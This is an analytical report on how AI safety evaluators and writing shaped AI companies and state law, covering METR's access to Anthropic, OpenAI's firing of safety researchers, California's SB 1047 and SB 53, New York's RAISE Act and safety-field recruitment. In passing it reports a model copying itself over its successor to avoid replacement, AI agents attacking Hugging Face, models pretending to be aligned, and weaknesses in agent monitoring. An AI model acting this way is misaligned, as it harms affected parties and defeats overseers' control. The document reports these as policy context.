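METR made its general argument for access before Anthropic set its terms, so the argument could have influenced them. METR's list of requests appeared only a day before the terms and can hardly have shaped them, but METR was also negotiating with the company. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. If that is right, Anthropic changed its decision, from wanting significant control over publication to accepting terms without a veto.

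That change may be due to METR's bargaining, the press reports that week, or the accord, which Anthropic had signed two weeks earlier. SecureBio's case is roughly comparable, since Anthropic was under the same public pressure when it dealt with SecureBio, yet SecureBio still needs approval to publish. This suggests that METR's reputation or persistence helped, although Anthropic says its work with SecureBio is at an early stage and that it may expand SecureBio's rights later.

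The wording is weaker evidence. Amodei's "embedded third-party evaluators" is very close to METR's phrase from March, but METR was describing work it had just done with Anthropic, and the phrase could have come from either of them. Amodei names METR as a suitable evaluator, not as the source of the idea, and he cites as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, sees another model in the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Anyone who knew about either could have thought of embedded evaluators without reading METR.

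Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the access as following from Amodei's essay and the accord, and mentions METR's reviews over the past year as earlier work together. It is therefore clearer evidence of a working relationship than of the influence of any text.

The summer's incidents explain the timing of the public promises fairly well. Amodei and Altman made theirs two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and two weeks after METR showed how much outsiders could find out about the attack. On 28 July, METR had published a guide to how independent researchers could investigate such incidents and what access they might need. OpenAI may have used the guide when it gave METR access, but the two organisations were probably already talking when the guide came out.

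Anthropic had been widening METR's access since 2025, which the incidents don't explain, and Amodei had asked for independent evaluation in June, before the attack. Without METR, Anthropic would probably still have hired some outside assessor by the end of 2026 because of the accord, but it might well have been a consultancy with a narrower job and less freedom to publish. METR probably contributed most by already existing, with staff who could do the work, and by asking for more access each time. It built this influence over several years, and little of it came from any single post.

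### What the evaluators have changed

METR's tests have led to some useful improvements, but no evaluator is known to have stopped or delayed a release. Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses that METR found in the company's monitoring in March, although none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. METR also recommended changes to OpenAI's risk experiments on its gpt-oss models in 2025 and published OpenAI's follow-up alongside the recommendations.

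The effect on what the public learns is easier to see. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a great deal but hadn't yet doubled its pace. In a private version, its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was also plausible. METR could point out the difference because it had read the private version, and it calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

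METR published its own assessment on 5 November. It used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose over the previous year and a half. Scores were rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The two figures may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

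Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The October terms allow METR to say so publicly.

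Anthropic announced a delay to its next model 25 days after METR's assessment. The delay was meant to slow the kind of progress METR had measured, but in September Amodei had already given faster AI research as a reason for pacing. The assessment may have made him more confident, though there is no sign that it changed his mind.

### What "independent" means

METR has staff ties to the companies it assesses. Its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and its staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). METR says it takes no money from the AI companies it evaluates or from their employees. Its funding comes mainly from donations, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. The companies give it access to their models and large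 amounts of free use for testing.

METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks this understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges suspects that METR would have to step aside if anyone applied that standard. Bak-Coleman makes a broader complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, including METR, that called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators in an open letter. He finds that the same people move between several of the members and that effective altruists fund many of them.

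The most widely read accusation concerns Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose philanthropy funds much of the field. Kevin Bass, a blogger, claims that Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps finance METR through two organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. *Forbes* estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of the company, which could be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that a foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares hadn't gone to his organisation. Protos reported the exchange in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but didn't check Bass's claim.

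A better documented link dates from 2022, when Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC, METR's parent at the time. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, is married to Anthropic's president and now works at the company.

METR's funding rule, as METR describes it, doesn't cover a donor who owns shares in a company it evaluates. Anthropic's condition that evaluators not hold its equity doesn't clearly cover their donors either. Such a donor could influence a review without asking for a favorable one, because METR's staff could guess what might upset the donor. There is no evidence that this has happened. METR relies on disclosure to answer doubts about its work. In NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, it promised to describe openly "the scope, access,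 and other limitations" of its work. Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but it doesn't remove a conflict of interest.

The team's size would be a problem even with full financial independence. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He expects they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave some things unreviewed.

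METR's November findings look like evidence of independence, because METR corrected the impression Anthropic had given and complained about redactions. But the finding of rapid acceleration also supported Amodei's case for pacing, so a finding Anthropic badly wanted kept private would be a better test.

The ties that make METR less independent probably also helped it gain access. Anthropic wants evaluators who can recognise when a test has gone wrong, for example because a model is only pretending to be aligned, and many people with that experience have worked at AI companies. Companies also find it easier to share internal records with people whose judgement and discretion they already trust. A critic without those ties would have a stronger claim to independence, but might never see the private version of a risk report.

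### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Korbak and Balesni were first and second author on the 2025 paper on readable reasoning. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reprinted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang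 warned that others who raised concerns or worked closely with such groups could be fired next.

OpenAI says all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote, in a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach went beyond what the three had described and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the three broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI used the rule as an excuse to fire them.

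Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts, and in November it chose Apollo and three others. On 22 October METR also published the results of a new exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring of its agents and found several new weaknesses, though they may have done much of the work before the dismissals.

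Even with this access, evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. METR asked for private staff interviews less than two weeks after the dismissals. An OpenAI employee in such an interview would have to guess how much it was safe to say, because the company hasn't publicly explained what Korbak and Balesni did wrong.

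## From outside proposals to state AI laws

California's AI whistleblower law, signed a year before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, protects certain employees who report dangers to a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. It doesn't protect them if they talk to an outside evaluator such as METR. Because legislatures publish drafts of their bills and list the groups for and against them, we can trace outside influence on a law like this one in more detail than influence on a company's decision.

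### The bill that failed

That history starts with SB 1047, a bill that Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, took through the legislature in 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) names three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, the nonprofit that later helped organise the employees' letter on pacing. In California, a bill's sponsors are often outside groups that propose it and help draft it. The sponsorship shows that safety advocates worked directly with a legislator instead of relying on him to find their posts, though it doesn't show who wrote which clause.

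Before the bill's defeat, Wiener told Lawfare that he had started work on it a year and a half earlier. If he remembered correctly, he began by about March 2023, six months before Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy.

The March 2024 version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or expected to perform as well as such a model. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If it couldn't, the developer needed strong security, a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. If an unreasonable risk of severe harm remained, the developer couldn't start training.

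Amendments softened the bill over the summer. A nine-member board replaced the proposed state agency, and the final version applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It still required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and several industry associations campaigned against the bill, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). They predicted that it would hamper innovation, and OpenAI added that national security was a matter for the federal government. The legislature passed it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

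In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later, he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and applies most of its requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its coverage is at least as narrow, so his objection can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The more likely reason is that SB 53 requires much less of companies.

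### Two outside texts and the statute

Sixteen days after the veto, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) in TIME. Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a research institute, had opposed SB 1047, while Kokotajlo had supported it. They agreed that the public knew too little about what AI companies were building, and proposed four measures that could become laws or voluntary commitments. Ball later joined the Trump White House and then OpenAI.

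After the veto, Newsom also commissioned a report from a group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) was published in June 2025. The experts came mostly from universities and the Carnegie Endowment, so it counts as independent writing. But the governor had asked for it, which guaranteed it a kind of attention that a forum post doesn't get.

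The table compares both texts with the enacted law, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces. "Copied" means the law adopts a distinctive design or wording, and "similar" means it has the same aim but a different or weaker approach.

| Proposal | What SB 53 does | Match |
|---|---|---|
| **TIME article** | | |
| Tell the public when a major new ability first appears | Developers send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Similar |
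| Publish the goals a model is trained to follow | Nothing | Absent |
| Publish the case for a model's safety, with redactions | Developers publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, with redactions | Similar |
| Protect whistleblowers roughly as SB 1047 would have | Protects employees who work on serious safety risks | Similar |
| **Expert report** | | |
| Be open about risks and how developers reduce them | The same published framework and summaries | Similar |
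| Require developers to report incidents and let users report them too | Developers must report, and members of the public may | Copied |
| Protect reports of dangers that break no law | Covers specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks | Similar |
| Have outsiders evaluate safety | Developers describe how they use outsiders, but needn't use any | Absent as a duty |
| Make thresholds easy to update | A state department recommends changes every year | Similar |
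| Avoid thresholds based on a developer's size | Uses a revenue threshold | Absent |

Nothing in SB 53 is clearly copied from the TIME article, and the article's most distinctive ideas are the least reflected in the law. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted the public to learn about new abilities before release, but SB 53 has developers send the risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services and exempts those summaries from public records requests. An earlier draft would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal use. The law also requires developers to state a model's "intended uses", which are much less informative than the principles they trained it to follow.

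The two closest matches, on transparency and whistleblowers, were already in SB 1047. The bill would have given the public redacted versions of developers' safety records, and Ball told Lawfare that openness about safety plans was a smart idea that came out of it. The article recommends the final wording of the bill's whistleblower protections as a starting point. Kokotajlo had earlier named these protections as one reason for backing the bill, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

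Wiener wrote both bills, so he knew his own clauses before Ball and Kokotajlo published their magazine article. They noticed early that transparency was the part of SB 1047 that both its critics and its supporters could accept. They predicted the compromise well, but there is no sign that their article helped bring it about. SB 53 would very probably look the same if they hadn't published it.

### The governor's experts

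The links to the expert report are much stronger. The statute names the expert group in its opening findings. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Wiener said he had written the bill to align with the group's conclusions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that September, sets passages from the report beside the provisions they support and says the incident reporting system incorporates one of the report's recommendations.

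Wiener had a reason to stress this connection, because he needed the signature of the governor who had appointed the experts. The report also gave him much of what he already wanted. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out that the report's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed, although one of the report's leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. The main thing missing was a serious discussion of legal liability. The report may therefore have mattered most as political cover, because it let Newsom sign a milder version of a bill he had rejected and say he was following expert advice.

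Legislators also ignored some of the report's advice. It warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek had shown. Three business associations quoted this warning in a letter asking for changes to SB 53, but legislators kept the revenue threshold, which they had recently raised from $100 million to $500 million.

On this point SB 53 is closer to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which argued that summer that regulation should cover large AI developers and not particular models. But SB 53 also uses a computing threshold for models, and its findings give a familiar political reason for sparing smaller companies, which is to avoid burdening them. The match is therefore weak evidence that the paper persuaded anyone.

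SB 53's text most closely matches that of SB 1047, which was vetoed. Both bills use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and include plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. They also share an unusual test for harm by AI acting on its own, based on whether its conduct would be a crime if a person had done it. The 10²⁶ figure could also have come from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but together the three details leave little doubt that SB 53 descends from SB 1047. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project. The advocates influenced the law mainly through this sponsorship, not through their publications.

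Published research helped make the case for the law. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and describes an Apollo Research experiment in which a model due for replacement copied itself over its successor. It also cites *AI 2027* in a footnote about how soon AGI might arrive. The committee wrote the analysis for a hearing on 11 September, six days after the last amendments, so the footnote can't have shaped the law's text. But it does document an official use of the scenario, which Vance's remark does not.

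### What was lost on the way

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models, and it omits almost everything in SB 1047 that could have stopped a company from doing something.

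| Subject | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down a dangerous model | Developer must be able to do it | No such duty |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Independent audits | Required | Planned from 2030, then dropped |
| Updating the rules | A new state board | Yearly advice to legislators |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
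| Large data centres | Must check customers who might train a covered model | No such duty |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. But SB 1047's fines were for harm or an imminent threat to public safety, whereas SB 53 lets the state fine a company merely for breaking its own framework. That gives some legal force to promises that had been voluntary, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, though Karnofsky had been pushing for that change since before the law passed.

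Many of the cuts to SB 53 came late, after a stronger version had passed the Assembly committee by 10 votes to none. Legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's September analysis. They removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. As the analysis notes, those protections therefore don't cover outside auditors and testers.

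Legislators also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. If a foreign state steals a model's weights, for example, the developer has to report the theft only if it leads to death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents didn't injure anyone when they broke into Hugging Face. A similar attack would probably be reportable only if the agents had deceived their developer, outside a test designed to bring out such deception, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

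Finding out who asked for each cut is much harder. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments, and a spokesperson wouldn't name the people and organisations involved (*California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The legislature released letters to its committees in which opponents strongly objected to the early whistleblower clauses, but it released no records of direct contact with Wiener.

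### Who decided how strong the law would be

Company interests explain much of what survived. Anthropic, the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, told legislators that the bill would formalise practices it and many competitors already followed. The duties that would have cost companies more, such as audits and shutdown systems, disappeared. This fits Karnofsky's experience of policymakers.

Anthropic could also have supplied some of SB 53's content. In July 2025, it proposed in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* that developers be required to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and to explain how employees could raise concerns. Anthropic also wanted developers to keep copies of their frameworks for at least five years, and SB 53 makes them keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years. But five years is an ordinary period for keeping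 records, and SB 1047 contained the main elements of Anthropic's proposal before Anthropic made it.

Other companies mattered more for not publicly opposing the bill. Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2025 asking for their views, and most executives stayed neutral in public, according to the newsletter Project Liberty. Transformer reported that companies were still pushing back quietly. *How California struck a landmark law to rein in rogue AI* (DiFeliciantonio, 2025) also describes long negotiations between legislators, industry and academics. The companies didn't get everything their trade associations wanted, since the final law leaves out the associations' request for at least 60 days to correct violations without a penalty.

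Public opinion better explains why California passed a law than what the law requires. Wiener told Lawfare that people were worried about AI and glad somebody was trying to address their concerns. But ordinary voters don't have views on whether a company should report an incident within 3 days or 15. Campaign donations might have affected how hard politicians fought for or against a clause, but they don't explain where the clauses came from either.

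Outside advocates therefore seem to have supplied most of the options, while Newsom and the companies largely decided which ones California would adopt. Without those advocates, the state might still have passed an AI law by 2025, since Newsom said that safety rules were needed. But the law would have been less likely to address catastrophic risks from the largest models, because his veto message shows he was more interested in how people use AI in high-risk settings.

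### New York's version

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, but SB 1047, the bill he vetoed, had already been one. In ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum predicted that legislators elsewhere would copy SB 1047 or do something similar. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act the year after the veto.

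Like SB 53, the RAISE Act required a safety framework, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and it defined the main risks similarly. New York included these provisions without a panel appointed by Newsom, which suggests that SB 53 would have included them even if the panel had never met. According to the Assembly committee, the California experts had recommended two of the features that SB 53 had and RAISE lacked: a report on each released model and an internal process for reporting problems. The experts' report is more likely to have influenced these two features than the shared ones. New York isn't a perfect comparison, though, since its legislators could have read the California experts' work too.

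RAISE's fines are a more distinctive sign that it drew on SB 1047. The version that passed New York's legislature set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's fines were 10% and 30% of the cost of training, and it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the fines for the cheapest covered model would have been about $10 million and $30 million. That match is hard to explain as a coincidence. RAISE and the March 2024 version of SB 1047 also share a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, though that deadline is common in rules on data breaches.

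If New York borrowed from SB 1047, the three outside groups that sponsored it influenced a second state even though the bill failed. They didn't control the final terms in New York either. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, published by Mondaq in April 2026, reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than a year after the legislature first passed it.

### Proposals without a law

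Ball and Kokotajlo, who came from opposite sides of the SB 1047 debate, proposed that AI developers publish their training goals. They argued that users could then tell whether a model's behaviour was intended, outsiders could find mistakes in the goals, and citizens would know what principles increasingly powerful systems were being taught. The proposal would also have taken little extra work, because OpenAI and Anthropic already published documents of this kind. But California left it out of its law, and the Assembly committee's comparison doesn't list it among RAISE's requirements. So legislators don't automatically adopt a clear proposal, even if it matches what leading companies do. The sponsors may have preferred to use their limited influence on other clauses, or nobody may have pressed for this one.

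The more ambitious *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a July 2026 supplement to Plan A, sets out who should see the companies' algorithms, who should have real-time access to their data centres, and how soon others should learn about experiments and training runs. No legislature has adopted it. The plan was only months old at the end of 2026, and a US state couldn't enact most of it anyway, because it is designed for a deal between the United States and China.

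SB 1047's central requirement was that developers rule out dangerous abilities or add safeguards before training. It is a fairer example because legislators had time to consider it and it went through many drafts. The outside sponsors found a legislator to introduce the idea and got a version of it through both chambers of the legislature in California, the most populous state. The governor then vetoed the bill, and SB 53 didn't bring the requirement back.

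## Whether safety writing changes who works at AI companies

A text can affect a company even if nobody there adopts its proposals. A student might read a book about the dangers of AI, train in the field, take a job at a frontier developer and, years later, argue against a release that the company then calls off. The book influenced that decision only if the student would otherwise have chosen a different career, the company wouldn't have hired someone equally cautious instead, and the argument changed the outcome. There is much more evidence about career choices than about the later steps.

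### What draws people in

The most useful figures come from a 2023 survey described in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* by Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. Asya's team asked people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, which four influences had mattered most to their careers. Respondents wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. The 329 people counted in the results included employees of AI companies, staff at research and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers.

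| Influence | Share who put it in their top four |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| The forum LessWrong | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 3% |
| MATS, a research training programme | 2% |
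| An online course on AGI safety | 2% |

Adding the philosopher Peter Singer and Holden Karnofsky's blog brings the total to 106 mentions of seven authors. Between 11% and 32% of respondents named at least one of the seven, depending on how much the mentions overlapped. Singer and MacAskill are also better known for writing about charity and ethics than about AI.

Asya's stories of individual careers show why it is hard to separate writing from personal contact. Someone handed Marius Hobbhahn, who later wrote the short-timeline plan, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, received Ord's book *The Precipice* when he started at Harvard. But he also joined a small group that met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk, went to a workshop and a bootcamp, applied for an internship at Redwood Research,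 and joined OpenAI after several people convinced him to. Adam Kaufman of Redwood already thought superintelligence would be frightening but didn't expect it in his lifetime. He joined a reading group at Harvard, where he made most of his close friends, and as language models improved, he gradually came to see the problem as urgent.

Asya picked people whose work seemed valuable, so their stories can't show how common each route is. The survey covered only people who were already in the field or close to it. It missed those who read *Superintelligence* and went into unrelated work, so we can't calculate how much reading the book raises the chance of working on AI safety. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read such a book. The funder also had an interest in the results, because it ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, and 60% of respondents named a programme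 or organisation that it was funding.

Other surveys recruited readers more directly. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* uses a 2021 survey by the group AI Safety Support. The survey's organiser tried to spread it as widely as possible, but estimated from the timing of the responses that half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Another survey in the analysis, with 61 respondents, was advertised on LessWrong, so its respondents may have been more likely to think LessWrong mattered. Outside these circles, Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment.

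All these surveys came before the plans and scenarios of 2024 to 2026. The books and essays that respondents named mostly argue that AI is dangerous, or that readers should use their careers to do good. They don't cover which precautions a racing developer should take. So there is fairly good evidence that safety writing in general helps recruit people, but these surveys provide no evidence that a minimal plan or *AI 2027* has done so.

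### What training programmes add

MATS places researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks, with a possible extension. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people have taken part since late 2021, and 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. An earlier MATS notice gave 80%, but it counted only people who had finished before 2025, so the lower figure doesn't show that graduates are doing worse.

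MATS names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the employers of its alumni but doesn't publish how many joined each. An analysis of a 2025 alumni survey by MATS has a column for frontier developers, with values between 50% and 100% for each cohort. These values can't be a sensible count, because nearly all the same respondents supposedly also worked at AI safety organisations.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked at more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and suggests that most of those working in AI safety are at non-profits and only a minority are at companies. The author relied on LinkedIn profiles, AI tools and personal judgement about which jobs counted, and calls the results directional.

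Writing accounts for only part of these careers. In the 2025 survey, 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés, 24 with giving them professional contacts and 21 with a mentor's reference. The 123 respondents chose to take part, and many were probably the more successful graduates. MATS is also very selective, with about 120 offers to roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme, and some of the people it chose would have found research jobs without it.

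A book may have led some people to apply to a training programme such as MATS, which then gave them the skills and contacts to get hired. Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which he founded, almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. He might never have applied without *Superintelligence*, but he studied machine learning for years between reading the book and applying.

Recruits can also end up making AI more capable. A commenter under *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, who calls MATS graduates "our alumni", says eight of them work in safety for every one in capabilities. Another commenter argues that even an equal split would help because there are so few safety researchers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that added 500 to each group would improve the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1.

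This test is lenient because, with the same starting numbers, the ratio would improve slightly even if 900 of 1,000 new recruits went into capabilities and 100 into safety. If what matters is the time left before AI becomes dangerous, the harm from those 900 people could outweigh the benefit of the better ratio. A commenter on the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* thinks 80,000 Hours is probably more responsible than any other organisation for the many people influenced by effective altruism who work on capabilities, but doesn't say how many there are.

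### More safety posts

The AI safety field grew from roughly 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, counting both technical and other work. These rough estimates include non-profits, and they don't show whether safety has become a larger part of what companies do. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, so it could have hired many more safety researchers while their share of the staff fell.

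Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried instead to measure what share of the companies' published research was about safety. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and used an AI model to classify each as safety work or not from its title. By his estimate, the safety share rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell markedly at Anthropic.

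The results are weak evidence of how companies divide their effort. As commenters pointed out, Finke left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which could account for at least some of the fall. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which makes its safety share look smaller. All three companies keep most of their research on improving frontier models secret. A company that moved half its safety researchers to secret work on its next model might publish less safety research, but a company would appear to care more about safety if it simply stopped publishing capabilities research. Finke himself calls the link between his measure and what he wanted to know dubious.

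Even a reliable count wouldn't show that recruits caused companies to create the posts, and no company is known to have created safety posts because more people wanted them. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, says in Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that the field grew because of increased exposure to AI, and that safety research really got going after ChatGPT. Companies also need safety staff to satisfy customers and regulators. Writing may still have helped companies fill these posts by supplying suitable applicants. In 2023, 80,000 Hours wrote that AI companies often had too few people to develop good internal policies.

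### Whether those staff change decisions

Any one author probably brings few people into a company. If a developer hires 40 safety researchers, 11% of them credit Yudkowsky's writing, and half of those would have come anyway, his writing has added about two people. They could matter a great deal if one of them runs a team or sits on the board, but most recruits start in junior jobs. 80,000 Hours told its readers that they probably wouldn't influence many specific decisions unless they were very senior, though they could become part of a company's "conscience". It also reported that some experts warned that employees may come to share their colleagues' views without hearing a good argument for them.

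Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy, is the clearest example of a writer who gained that kind of authority. But the rewrite removed the general promise to pause, so hiring people who worry about AI doesn't guarantee that a company will slow down.

The departures from OpenAI in 2024 are the best-known evidence that safety staff often lose such arguments. In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its remaining members to other teams.

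Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the month before because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. That August, he told *Fortune* that about 30 people had once worked on AGI safety at the company and about 16 remained. His count depends on whom he included, and he was a critic of the company by then. In October, Miles Brundage left and OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, where he had been an adviser.

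These people had influence over their own research, but Leike's account suggests that they couldn't get the resources OpenAI had publicly promised them. That is strong evidence against the idea that hiring safety-minded people is enough to change a company's priorities. But resignations are a biased sample, because people who win an argument usually stay and don't announce it. People also resign for different reasons. Sutskever didn't publicly blame OpenAI's approach to safety when he left, and Brundage said he wanted more freedom to publish.

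Leaving did change one decision at OpenAI. The company had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce them and released former staff from them. The change made it easier for insiders to speak publicly, but it took a resignation and a news story to bring about, and it didn't slow the development of any model.

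Formal power wasn't always enough either. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever and two directors with ties to effective altruism, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board had accused him of not being consistently candid and didn't say that the dispute was about safety, so the episode is limited evidence about the influence of safety concerns. It does show that even a majority of directors could do little without the support of employees and investors. The more than 1,200 people who signed the 2026 letter on pacing may have had more leverage, since a company can't easily replace them all.

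### The founders who read the warnings

Writing about AI risk probably had its largest effect on these companies before they had any safety teams. In 2010, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, later renamed MIRI. Around that time they met Peter Thiel, who was helping to fund the institute, and his investment firm became one of DeepMind's first backers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays. He also invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021.

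OpenAI's founders had read the warnings too. Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014, and Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject in February 2015. That May, Altman emailed Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They announced OpenAI in December.

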